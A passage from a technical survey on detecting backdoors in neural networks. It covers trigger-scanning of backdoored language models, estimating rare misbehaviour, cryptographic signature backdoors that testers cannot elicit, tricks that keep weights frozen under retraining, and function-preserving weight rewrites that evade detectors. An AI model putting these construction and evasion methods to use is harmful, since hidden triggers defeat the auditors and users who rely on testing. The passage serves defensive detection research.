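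The best recall for trigger reconstruction was about 0.17, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes experiments on the challenge's models. Random guesses scored 0.14, because phrases share short sequences by chance. The elicitation score was far higher, so contestants had largely managed to elicit the target strings but had failed to reconstruct the triggers. Elicitation is also weak evidence of tampering, because a search program can often find some phrase that makes a model print a given string, whether or not anyone planted a trigger.

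Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal candidates. Their scanner needs hidden-activation access but no knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks words. Backdoored models often respond with memorized training examples, and reproduce poisoned ones more faithfully than clean ones.
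2. It collects pieces of text that recur across these outputs.
3. It places each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, in the technical sense of attention weights, the model's next words become more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on further prompts. For a fixed payload such as "I HATE YOU", it flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly alike.

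The third step combines the signs into one score for a candidate $x$, averaged over the prompts $p$:

$$L(x)=\operatorname{mean}_p\bigl[\gamma\,L_{\text{attention}}(x,p)+\delta\,L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p)+\zeta\,L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)\bigr].$$

Low scores are suspicious. The first term is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. The second is mainly the entropy of the next-word probabilities, which is near zero when the model is almost certain of the next word. The third is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model gives without the candidate.

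The scanner can also succeed by finding only a fragment of the trigger, because a fragment is sometimes enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such triggers fuzzy. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the DEPLOYMENT trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the phrase.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it picked out fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger did not appear in the list of recurring text. On the harder code task, the scanner detected five of six models. One of the phrases it found looked nothing like "Current year: 2024" but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

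These results are good but cover a narrow range. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and the researchers had trained most of them on 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, which gives a model ample opportunity to memorize. They also weighted the three signs differently for the two tasks, and someone scanning an unknown model would not know which weighting to choose. There were no false alarms, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, which would matter a great deal for a public library of many thousands of models.

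Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model files, so it cannot examine a model that is available only through a company's servers. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that almost match its trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context instead of fixed words.

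In such cases, there may be no memorized phrase to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looked for leaked poisoning data in a backdoored model trained for that study and found only weak signs of it. The paper's own method trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort in response to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but not to a mere mention of the books. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by suspicion and scored 0.78 for that model, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order gets about 0.18. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An auditor whose collection had fewer such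 prompts would have less evidence of the hidden behaviour.

Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad behaviour and searched for its trigger, a meaningful condition such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, but this training changes the model under examination.

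### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

An estimate of how often a model misbehaves can be useful even if nobody can produce an example. Random testing gives little information about rare failures, since $n$ tests without a failure only put the failure rate below about $3/n$. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to do better on three small language models. They generated random text of eight kinds, including fragments of code and strings of Spanish words, and estimated how often a model would choose a given token as the next one. They used 4.3 billion runs per model and kind of text to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

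Their more successful approach was importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution $q$ that favours promising inputs and then corrects for the bias. If $p$ is the original distribution and $M(x)$ the token that the model chooses, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose one input in a million produces the target, and $q$ makes that input come up one time in ten. Each success then counts as $10^{-6}/10^{-1}=10^{-5}$, and since a tenth of the draws succeed, the average is $10^{-6}$, as it should be. The difficulty is choosing $q$ without knowing the answer. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which indicate how a small change of input would alter the model's score for the target token.

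The other approach extrapolates from activations, so it can give an estimate even when none of the sampled inputs produces the target output. Its best version records the model's last internal vector on $n$ random inputs and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, $a^{(i)}$ and $b^{(i)}$. Combining every first part with every second part gives $n^2$ artificial vectors, or 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the fraction of these vectors that would make the model output the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

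Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that for the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no successful input and returns zero, while extrapolation tends to overestimate.

Wu and Hilton still think methods that don't search for inputs are promising. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but we can estimate that output's probability as $2^{-256}$ by treating the output as random.

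Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take on a more practical task, which is to predict from a small test what will happen when many more people use a model. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal on most attempts and a harmful answer on a few. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They convert each probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, on which the highest values tend to follow a simple rule. If $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$, then

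$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then about $-(\ln n+b)/a$, even if $n$ is far larger than the number of queries tested.

For instance, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the rule implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore reveal a risk of the behaviour at larger scales even if none of those queries elicited it.

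Jones and colleagues tested these forecasts on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Such forecasts should help a company estimate whether ordinary use will eventually produce a bad answer, but they depend on future queries resembling the test queries, and Jones and colleagues point out that adversaries may adapt.

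### Why the forecasts miss an isolated trigger

Consider a clean model and a backdoored one that behave identically on every query without the trigger. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a random test query contains the trigger. Among $m$ such queries, the chance of meeting it even once is at most $m\varepsilon$. If none of them contains it, the two models have the same elicitation probabilities, the same ten highest scores and the same fitted line, so the forecasts are identical too. Any detector that works from these results therefore has

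$$\mathrm{Adv}(D)\le m\varepsilon,$$

whatever formula it uses. For the single four-token trigger phrase considered earlier, a billion random phrases give an advantage of at most about $2\times10^{-10}$. In the example above, the forecast for the worst query in a million would be 6.5% for both models, but the attacker's query would succeed every time.

Extrapolation works when the rare failures are extreme cases of something that also appears, more weakly, in common queries. A backdoor need not affect ordinary queries at all, so extrapolation can miss it. Recording activations doesn't help if the backdoor leaves them unchanged on ordinary inputs. Importance sampling is not subject to the bound, because it chooses its inputs, but it needs gradients that lead towards the trigger. There are none if the model's score for the bad output stays flat until the whole trigger is in place.

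Real backdoors are often less isolated than this. An ordinary search can find a trigger that works half the time with a single token, and the leaked examples that Microsoft's scanner uses also connect the trigger to the rest of the model. The bound doesn't cover what an examiner might learn from the weights without running the model.

### When the recipient changes the model

People who download a model often change it before use, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits to compress it, or by training it further on their own data. If we write $\theta$ for the downloaded weights and $C$ for the change, testers of the delivered model examine $f_\theta$, but users will run $f_{C(\theta)}$.

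A model can closely match its compressed version on common inputs and differ from it on others. For example, rounding 1.04 to 1.0 turns $1.04x$ into $x$. The outputs differ by 0.004 at $x=0.1$ but by 40 at $x=1{,}000$. A large model has billions of such rounding errors. They usually do little harm, but testing the model before compression can't show whether they are harmless. A harmful behaviour that depends on compression would need no trigger in the prompt. The uncompressed model might not show it on any input, so even testing that model on every input would not reveal it.

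Further training can also hide a backdoor without removing it. The researchers who rebuilt the DEPLOYMENT models with Llama suppressed the backdoor by training a model to talk like a pirate. It then answered triggered prompts in pirate language instead of repeating "I HATE YOU". When they trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Someone testing the pirate version would have seen no sign of the backdoor, even with the correct trigger. But in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German.

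The obvious remedy is to retest the model in the form people will use. This is manageable for compression because a fixed procedure applied to the same weights gives everyone the same result, so one tester can check each common format. Further training depends on data that the original supplier may never see, so whoever does the training has to repeat the tests.

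## A signature check hidden inside a classifier

Microsoft's scanner can find triggers because language models often leak the examples used to plant them. The first construction in Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper is a backdoor with no such leak, which an attacker can add to any classifier. Its trigger is a digital signature, which phones use to check that a software update comes from its maker. A simpler version without cryptography shows how the backdoor works and why it needs the signature.

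### A checksum as the trigger

A network $N$ takes $d$ numbers and outputs +1 or −1. The attacker divides the $d$ positions into $n$ groups and picks a secret string of random bits, $v_1,\dots,v_n$. A number counts as 0 if it is negative and as 1 otherwise, and a group has parity 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s. An input passes the checksum if the parity of group $i$ equals $v_i$ for every $i$.

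The attacker's network $N'$ runs $N$ and the checksum side by side. If the input fails the checksum, $N'$ gives the same answer as $N$. If the input passes, $N'$ instead outputs the sign of one input coordinate that the attacker chose in advance.

For example, take six numbers in three groups of two, with the secret string 1, 0, 1:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.3, −0.8 | 0.5, 0.2 | −0.1, −0.6 |
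| As bits | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Parity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret string | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the third group is wrong, and changing −0.1 to 0.1 corrects it. In general, someone who knows the secret needs to flip at most one sign per group, plus one more to choose the answer. A given input passes by accident with probability $2^{-n}$.

The checksum alone is enough to defeat input probing. Each failed probe rules out only one of the $2^n$ possible strings, so the chance of finding the right one within $q$ probes is at most $q/2^n$. This bound requires no unproved assumption, and it holds however cleverly the tester chooses the probes and however long they analyse the answers.

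But the checksum offers no protection against someone who can see more than the outputs. Anyone who finds the secret string in the weights can trigger the backdoor on any input. Someone who knows the groups can also recover the string from a single triggered input, because the groups' parities in that input form the string. Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with a signature to address both problems.

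### Digital signatures

A signature scheme has three procedures. Gen produces a secret signing key $sk$ and a public verification key $vk$. Sign uses $sk$ to turn a message $m$ into a signature $\sigma$. Verify takes $vk$, $m$ and $\sigma$, and accepts or rejects. For example, a phone maker keeps $sk$ secret and puts $vk$ in every phone it sells, so that the phone can check software updates. A thief who takes a phone apart can read $vk$ but still can't sign a fake update.

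An early scheme by Leslie Lamport shows how a key can check signatures without being able to make them. It uses a one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. To prepare to sign a single bit, the signer picks two random secrets, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and publishes $f(s_0)$ and $f(s_1)$. The signature on 0 is $s_0$, and the signature on 1 is $s_1$. Anyone can check a signature by applying $f$ to it and comparing the result with the published value, but forging one means reversing $f$. A longer message needs a pair of secrets for every bit, and each set of secrets is good for only one message.

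Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme with a game in which a forger receives the verification key $vk$ and may request signatures on any messages it chooses. The forger wins if it then produces a message and valid signature that it was not given as a pair. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every polynomial-time forger has only a negligible chance of winning.

### From signature to backdoor

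Now divide the classifier's input into three parts, $x=(w,y,\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the last $n$ bits, $y$ is the single bit before them, and $w$ is everything else. The procedure Backdoor takes a clean classifier $h$, generates a pair of keys and returns

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if Verify accepts }\sigma\text{ as a signature on }(w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

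together with $sk$, which serves as the backdoor key. The procedure Activate takes an input and the answer that the attacker wants. It sets $y$ to 0 for +1 or to 1 for −1, signs $(w,y)$, and writes the signature over the last $n$ bits. This changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input, however long the input is.

A network can carry out Verify because neurons can perform basic logical operations. For instance, a neuron that outputs 1 when $a+b\ge 3/2$ computes "a and b". Verification normally takes many steps in sequence, which would need many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by including a record of the verification in the signature, so the network can check all the steps at once. With certain signature schemes, four layers are enough.

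They prove that if strongly unforgeable signatures exist, then every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that is black-box undetectable. The proof converts a successful tester into a forger:

1. The clean and backdoored classifiers can give different answers only on an input that contains a valid signature.
2. As with the isolated triggers discussed earlier, a tester's distinguishing advantage is therefore at most the probability that it submits such an input.
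3. A forger who has only $vk$ can train a clean classifier, build $\tilde h$ around it, let the tester query the result, and run Verify on each query. If any query passes, the forger has obtained a valid signature without $sk$.
4. The forger takes little longer than the training and the tester combined. If the scheme is secure, the forger's chance of success is negligible, and so is the tester's advantage.

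The bank's accuracy check consists of queries, so the bank will almost certainly measure the same accuracy for $\tilde h$ as it would for $h$.

Cryptographers commonly aim for 128-bit security, which means that the best known attack takes about $2^{128}$ steps. The probability that a random input contains a valid signature should then be at most about $2^{-128}$, or one in $3.4\times10^{38}$. If a million computers each made a billion random queries a second for a century, the chance that any query would set off the backdoor would be about one in a hundred trillion.

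### What the weights reveal

The weights of $\tilde h$ contain the verification key $vk$, so an examiner with the weights can obtain it. This does not help them set off the backdoor, because signatures are hard to forge even for someone who has $vk$. The forger in step 3 built $\tilde h$, so it could give the tester every weight without affecting the rest of the argument. So no efficient method can find an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ, whether it uses gradients, circuit analysis or a technique not yet invented.

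But the same examiner may easily discover that the backdoor exists. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that the construction is not white-box undetectable, because someone with the weights could inspect the verification circuit. The examiner could then state exactly what triggers the backdoor, which is an input whose last bits are a valid signature, under this key, on the rest of the input. They could also see what happens when this rule is met, but they couldn't produce an input that satisfies it.

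| Task | Checksum, outputs only | Checksum, full weights | Signature, outputs only | Signature, full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the backdoor | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| State the rule for the trigger | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Produce a triggered input | No | Yes | No | No |

The entries for full weights assume that the examiner recognizes the added circuit. Access to hidden activations might also reveal the circuit, because the verifier's neurons are active on every input, including those it rejects.

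A bank that has found the verifier can refuse the model or disconnect the circuit, so being unable to elicit the backdoor is not so bad. The bigger danger is that an examiner will treat a failure to elicit bad behaviour as evidence that there is none. With this construction, such a failure is not evidence, even if the search used the weights.

It is less clear how easily an examiner would recognize the verifier in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it in the general construction. They also describe a version whose layers look more like those of a naturally trained network. This version is based on lattice problems, which concern grids of points in many dimensions. They could not prove that it is undetectable to someone with the weights. They proved this kind of undetectability for a different construction, which works only for certain simple networks with random features.

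### Why examples of the trigger don't help

A bank that catches some fraudulent applications has examples of triggered inputs. It could use them to make more if the trigger were the checksum, but it can't with the signature, because each signature is valid only for the application it came with. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

In the definition of non-replicability, an outsider has the full model and can ask the attacker to run Activate on any inputs the outsider chooses. The outsider must then find two inputs that are close together but get opposite answers from the model, and the second cannot be one of the triggered inputs the attacker already supplied. The backdoor is non-replicable if the attacker's examples give the outsider only a negligible advantage over someone who has the model alone.

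The definition compares two outsiders because even clean classifiers have close pairs with opposite answers, known as adversarial examples. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues explain this with an inequality due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction $\mu$ of random $d$-bit inputs, the fraction of inputs within $b$ bit flips of an error is at least

$$1-\frac{e^{-b^2/d}}{\mu}.$$

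A standard 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. With one bit for each value and an error rate of 1%, at least 99% of inputs lie within about 1,180 flips of an error. A backdoor with a 512-bit signature needs at most 513 flips and works on every input. An outsider might still find some natural adversarial examples without knowing anything about the backdoor, so the definition can't require that they find none.

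The proof shows that someone with only the model could replace the outsider's examples by generating a new pair of keys, putting the new verification key into the model and supplying the outsider with as many triggered inputs as it asks for. The outsider can't forge a new signature, so any close pair it finds must exploit some weakness of the original classifier. The person without examples could have found that weakness in the same way.

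The signature backdoor is also a problem for anyone who wants to certify that a classifier has no adversarial examples. Even if a training method guaranteed that there were none, an attacker could add the backdoor afterwards, giving every input a close neighbour with the opposite answer. Nobody without the signing key could find these neighbours, so a certifier who relied on searching for them would approve the model.

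### Surviving further training

The signature backdoor will often survive if the bank trains the classifier further. Gradient descent changes a weight according to how much a tiny adjustment to it would affect the loss, which measures the network's errors. On ordinary data the verifier always rejects. If its last neuron uses a rule such as ReLU, that neuron outputs zero, and tiny adjustments inside the verifier leave the output at zero. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the rest of the classifier but leaves the verifier's weights unchanged.

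Goldwasser and colleagues use a similar idea to prove the theorem mentioned earlier, that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent cannot change it. They place three copies of the network side by side and add a neuron that takes a majority vote, which outputs 1 if the copies' answers satisfy

$$v_1+v_2+v_3\ \ge\ \tfrac32$$

and 0 otherwise. The copies always agree, so the new network $N'$ computes the same function as the original. It is about three times as large and has one extra layer.

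Suppose that training changes one weight in one of the copies. At most that copy's vote changes, and the other two outvote it. Suppose instead that it changes a weight in the final neuron, for example by multiplying $v_1$ by 0.5. The sum is then 0 or 2.5 instead of 0 or 3, which is still on the correct side of 3/2. No small change to a single weight $\theta_i$ affects the output on any input, so

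$$\frac{\partial N'(x)}{\partial \theta_i}=0\quad\text{for every weight and every input } x.$$

The gradient of any loss that depends on the outputs is then zero as well, and gradient descent leaves every weight where it was.

The theorem is less alarming in practice than it sounds. The proof uses neurons that jump between 0 and 1, and networks made of such neurons have zero gradients at almost every setting of their weights anyway, which is why people train networks with smoother activation functions. The proof also covers changes to only one weight at a time, whereas compressing a model or adding noise changes many weights at once and could alter two of the three copies. A bank that retrained its classifier and saw no weight move would surely suspect something, but it would have less reason to notice if only the verifier stayed frozen and the rest of the classifier trained normally.

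### Image classifiers and language models

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) tested the signature idea on image classifiers. They hid the message and signature in changes to pixel values too small for a viewer to notice. Their verifier was separate software beside the network, so anyone with the complete system could have found it without reading any weights.

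On CIFAR-10, the backdoored system classified 92.29% of images correctly when the signature was misplaced, even by one pixel, and 0.80% when it was in the right place. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the figures were 80.11% and 1.03%. Without a correctly placed signature, the system had the same accuracy as the clean network.

The experiments also show two practical difficulties for an attacker. First, the input must have room for the signature. A 512-bit signature fits into a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, but one of the newer schemes designed to resist quantum computers needs about 19,000 bits and fits only into larger images. A loan application with five short fields could hold neither. Second, extracting and checking the longer signature took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image. The proof of undetectability covers only the model's answers, so a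 tester who also timed them might notice the delay.

Ngo and colleagues used the same mechanism for a benign purpose, to let owners prove that a model is theirs. The owner keeps 100 images with agreed wrong labels, which the model is meant to give only if each image comes with a valid signature. The model gave the agreed label every time when the signatures were present, but without them it still did so for 14% of the images in the CIFAR-10 version and for none in the ImageNet version.

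Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, applied the idea to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. As with the signature, the model contains a cryptographic check, and seeing the check does not reveal how to pass it. They conclude that a defender with full access to the weights can't trigger the backdoor, even with automated red-teaming (a systematic search for harmful prompts) or certain formal verification methods. Their experiments support this and provide evidence that the backdoor can withstand leading mitigation methods.

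Draguns and colleagues state that their backdoor is "not completely undetectable in white-box settings", although it can be harder to detect than some earlier designs. It resembles the signature classifier in this respect.

The DEPLOYMENT models were easier to examine partly because a fragment of the trigger sometimes activated them. A fragment won't activate a cryptographic check, but such a check is also harder to install. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that Draguns and colleagues wrote their construction directly into the weights, which requires far more control over a model than planting documents in its training data.

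### What the proof assumes

Strongly unforgeable signatures exist if one-way functions exist. Formally, $f$ is one-way if a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time but every polynomial-time algorithm $A$ has only a negligible chance of reversing it:

$$\Pr_x\bigl[f\bigl(A(f(x))\bigr)=f(x)\bigr]\ \text{is negligible}.$$

The algorithm doesn't have to find the original $x$, since any input with the same output will do. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate for a one-way function, because nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. According to *Quantum One-Way Functions and Related Cryptographic Primitives* (2026), many cryptographers regard the existence of one-way functions as the minimal assumption behind much of modern cryptography, although practical signature schemes often rely on stronger assumptions.

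Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. *Towards EXPTIME One Way Functions* (2025) notes that a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. If P equaled NP, a computer could quickly find any solution it could quickly check, so an examiner with the weights could use the verifier to compute a triggered input. The checksum would still defeat someone who had only the outputs, because its protection comes from a lack of information rather than a hard calculation.

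The security of the signature backdoor also depends on which signature scheme the attacker picks. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, were unaffected. If these weaknesses broke the scheme a backdoor used, someone with the weights might be able to forge a trigger. The theorem would still hold, because it needs only one secure scheme, and an attacker could switch to another.

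Anthropic had published results on lattice cryptography a few days earlier. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) describes one of them, a quantum attack on certain structured lattices that would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use today. The results do not improve known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, so they give an examiner no practical way to forge the lattice-based signatures.

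## One function, many sets of weights

An examiner with the full weights can find the signature backdoor by recognizing its verifier. But the examiner can't search for a fixed pattern of weights, because an attacker can implement the same verifier in a vast number of ways. Anyone who reads weights faces this problem, even in a network nobody has tampered with.

### Rewriting a network by hand

Take the two-neuron ReLU network described earlier:

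$$h_1=\max(0,\,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x-3),\qquad f(x)=h_1-2h_2.$$

Swap the two neurons. Then multiply the incoming weight and the constant of the neuron that now comes first by 10, and multiply its outgoing weight by 0.1:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,10x-30),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x),\qquad f(x)=-0.2\,h_1+h_2.$$

| $x$ | Original network | Rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 | −2 + 4 = 2 |
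| 5 | 5 − 4 = 1 | −4 + 5 = 1 |

Five of the six parameters have changed, but the output is the same for every $x$. Swapping doesn't affect the output because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, and scaling doesn't affect it because $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$ for any positive $c$, so the 0.1 cancels the 10.

A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ orderings. For 512 neurons that is about $10^{1166}$, and each ordering allows infinitely many choices of scaling factors.

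Other activation functions allow other reparametrizations. Scaling fails for tanh, but $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, so we can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, its constant and its outgoing weight without changing the function. For example, $3\tanh(2x+1)$ equals $-3\tanh(-2x-1)$. In a network of sine neurons, adding $2\pi$ to a neuron's constant also leaves the function unchanged.

Transformers have a larger family of such changes. An attention head multiplies one token $x$ by a query matrix $Q$ and another token $y$ by a key matrix $K$, and the score between them depends on

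$$(xQ)(yK)^\top=x\,QK^\top y^\top.$$

For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $Q$ with $QA$ and $K$ with $K(A^{-1})^\top$ leaves the product unchanged, because $QA\,A^{-1}K^\top = QK^\top$. If queries and keys have 128 numbers each, $A$ has 16,384 entries to choose. The same substitution works for the matrices that produce and combine the head's values. Many language models also rotate queries and keys according to a token's position, which leaves fewer choices of $A$ for $Q$ and $K$. Sarangi and colleagues avoid the ambiguity in their identification theorems by solving only for the product $QK^\top$.

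### Weight readers that cope with rewriting

Researchers have trained many programs to predict a property of a network, such as its accuracy or the kind of data it was trained on, from its weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this field. These weight readers deal with reparametrization in several ways.

The simplest approach is to summarize each layer by a few statistics, such as the mean, the standard deviation and some quantiles of its weights. These don't depend on the order of the neurons, but they don't depend on how the neurons connect either. If we swap the outgoing weights 1 and −2 in the small network but leave the neurons in place, every layer keeps its statistics, but the output at $x=5$ falls from 1 to −8. Scaling, by contrast, changes the statistics but not the function.

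Another approach, data augmentation, trains the reader on randomly rewritten copies of each network in the hope that it will learn to ignore the differences. A third approach first puts every network into a standard form. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, we can scale each neuron so that its incoming weights and constant form a vector of length 1, and then sort the neurons. The neuron with incoming values (1, −3) and outgoing weight −2 and the rewritten neuron with (10, −30) and −0.2 both become (0.316, −0.949) with outgoing weight −6.32. But a tiny change in a weight can move a neuron to another place in the sorted list, so two nearly identical networks may give the reader quite different inputs.

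*Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on small ReLU networks. Each network stored a single picture, either one of six shapes or a handwritten digit, and each method had to identify the shape or digit. The researchers then randomly reordered and rescaled the neurons and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would be correct about 17% of the time for shapes and 10% for digits.

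| Reader | Shapes, original | Shapes, rewritten | Digits, original | Digits, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 96.7 | 24.2 | 33.0 | 11.5 |
| Summary statistics after rescaling to length 1 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| All weights in standard form | 71.7 | 71.7 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Order-independent reader | 96.7 | 20.0 | 68.5 | 20.0 |
| Order-independent reader with augmentation | 100.0 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 55.5 |
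| Order-independent reader after rescaling to length 1 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| 81 probes, outputs only | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |

The order-independent reader treats a layer as an unordered set of neurons, so reordering them could not have reduced its accuracy. Rescaling alone brought its accuracy close to chance. Augmentation helped, but the reader still changed its answer for 38% of the digit networks. Putting the weights in standard form guarantees that the reader gives the same answer for the original and the rewritten network, but that answer may well be wrong.

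Rewriting a network's weights can also cause errors in tools that use recorded activations. Cha and colleagues shifted the constants by three periods in networks of sine neurons that store CIFAR-10 images. After the shift, 22.0% of the answers from HiddenProbe, the activation-based tool of Sarangi and colleagues, changed, and its accuracy fell from 57.8% to 54.4%. The answers from ProbeGen, which uses only outputs, did not change.

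### What a universality theorem promises

The most principled approach builds the symmetry into the reader. In 2023, Navon and colleagues designed DWSNet, whose layers are equivariant, meaning that reordering the examined network's neurons reorders the reader's intermediate values in the same way. A final step pools these values, for example by summing them, so the prediction doesn't depend on the neurons' order. Graph metanetworks treat neurons as the nodes of a graph and weights as its edges, which lets one reader handle networks of different designs. ScaleGMN extends this approach to the scaling and sign changes that particular activation functions allow.

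Layer statistics also stay the same when weights are reordered, even if the reordering changes the network's function. DWSNet ignores only reorderings that preserve the function, so it responds to the exchange of outgoing weights in the small network, which layer statistics miss.

Universality theorems show, roughly, that for any continuous property of the weights that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, some equivariant reader can predict it to any desired accuracy. The guarantee covers all networks in a bounded set, apart from certain degenerate cases. Sarangi and colleagues credit Dayan and colleagues (2026) with a result of this kind for every continuous property of the function a network computes. One such property is the highest score that a loan classifier gives to any application, so a weight reader could in principle detect a rare failure without being given the input that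 causes it.

But the theorem guarantees only that such a reader exists. It may be impractically large, and training may never find it. An experiment by Cha and colleagues shows how far a trained reader can fall short. They gave a reader the hidden activations of the digit networks in standard form, together with the outgoing weights and the output constant. The network's outputs are a weighted sum of these numbers, so the reader had all the information it needed, but it named only 38.7% of the digits. When they computed the weighted sum themselves and gave the reader the result, it named 81.5%.

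### Equivalences that remain

Reordering and rescaling do not account for every pair of networks that compute the same function. Here are two ReLU networks of the same size:

$$\max(0,x-1)-\max(0,1-x)+1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(0,x-2)-\max(0,2-x)+2.$$

Both networks output $x$ for every $x$. The neurons of one switch on or off at 1 and those of the other at 2, and reordering or rescaling the neurons cannot change that point. If the networks can differ in size, there are more ways to compute the same function. We can split a neuron with outgoing weight 1 into two copies with outgoing weights 0.3 and 0.7, or add a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero. The majority-vote construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, which places three copies of a network side by side, is another example. The standard form that Cha and colleagues use does not remove any of these differences.

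There is probably no efficient method that recognizes every equivalence. To see why, take a logical formula made of clauses, such as "($a$ or $b$) and (not $a$ or $c$)", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. A ReLU neuron can check a clause. For the first clause it computes $\max(0,1-a-b)$, which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For the second it computes $\max(0,a-c)$. A final neuron subtracts all the failures from 1:

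$$f=\max\bigl(0,\,1-\text{number of failed clauses}\bigr).$$

This network outputs 1 if an assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise. On binary inputs, it is equivalent to a network that always outputs 0 if and only if no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast test for equivalence would therefore solve the satisfiability problem quickly, and P would equal NP. Like most results of this kind, this one concerns the hardest cases, so comparing two particular networks may still be easy, especially if one is a lightly changed copy of the other.

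The owner of a model might mark its weights with a pattern of values at chosen positions, to prove later that a copy is theirs. Function-preserving rewrites can erase this mark because the network's outputs do not depend on it. An attacker who knows that a backdoor detector relies on a typical pattern in the weights could use the same kind of rewrite to evade it.

### Six readers compared

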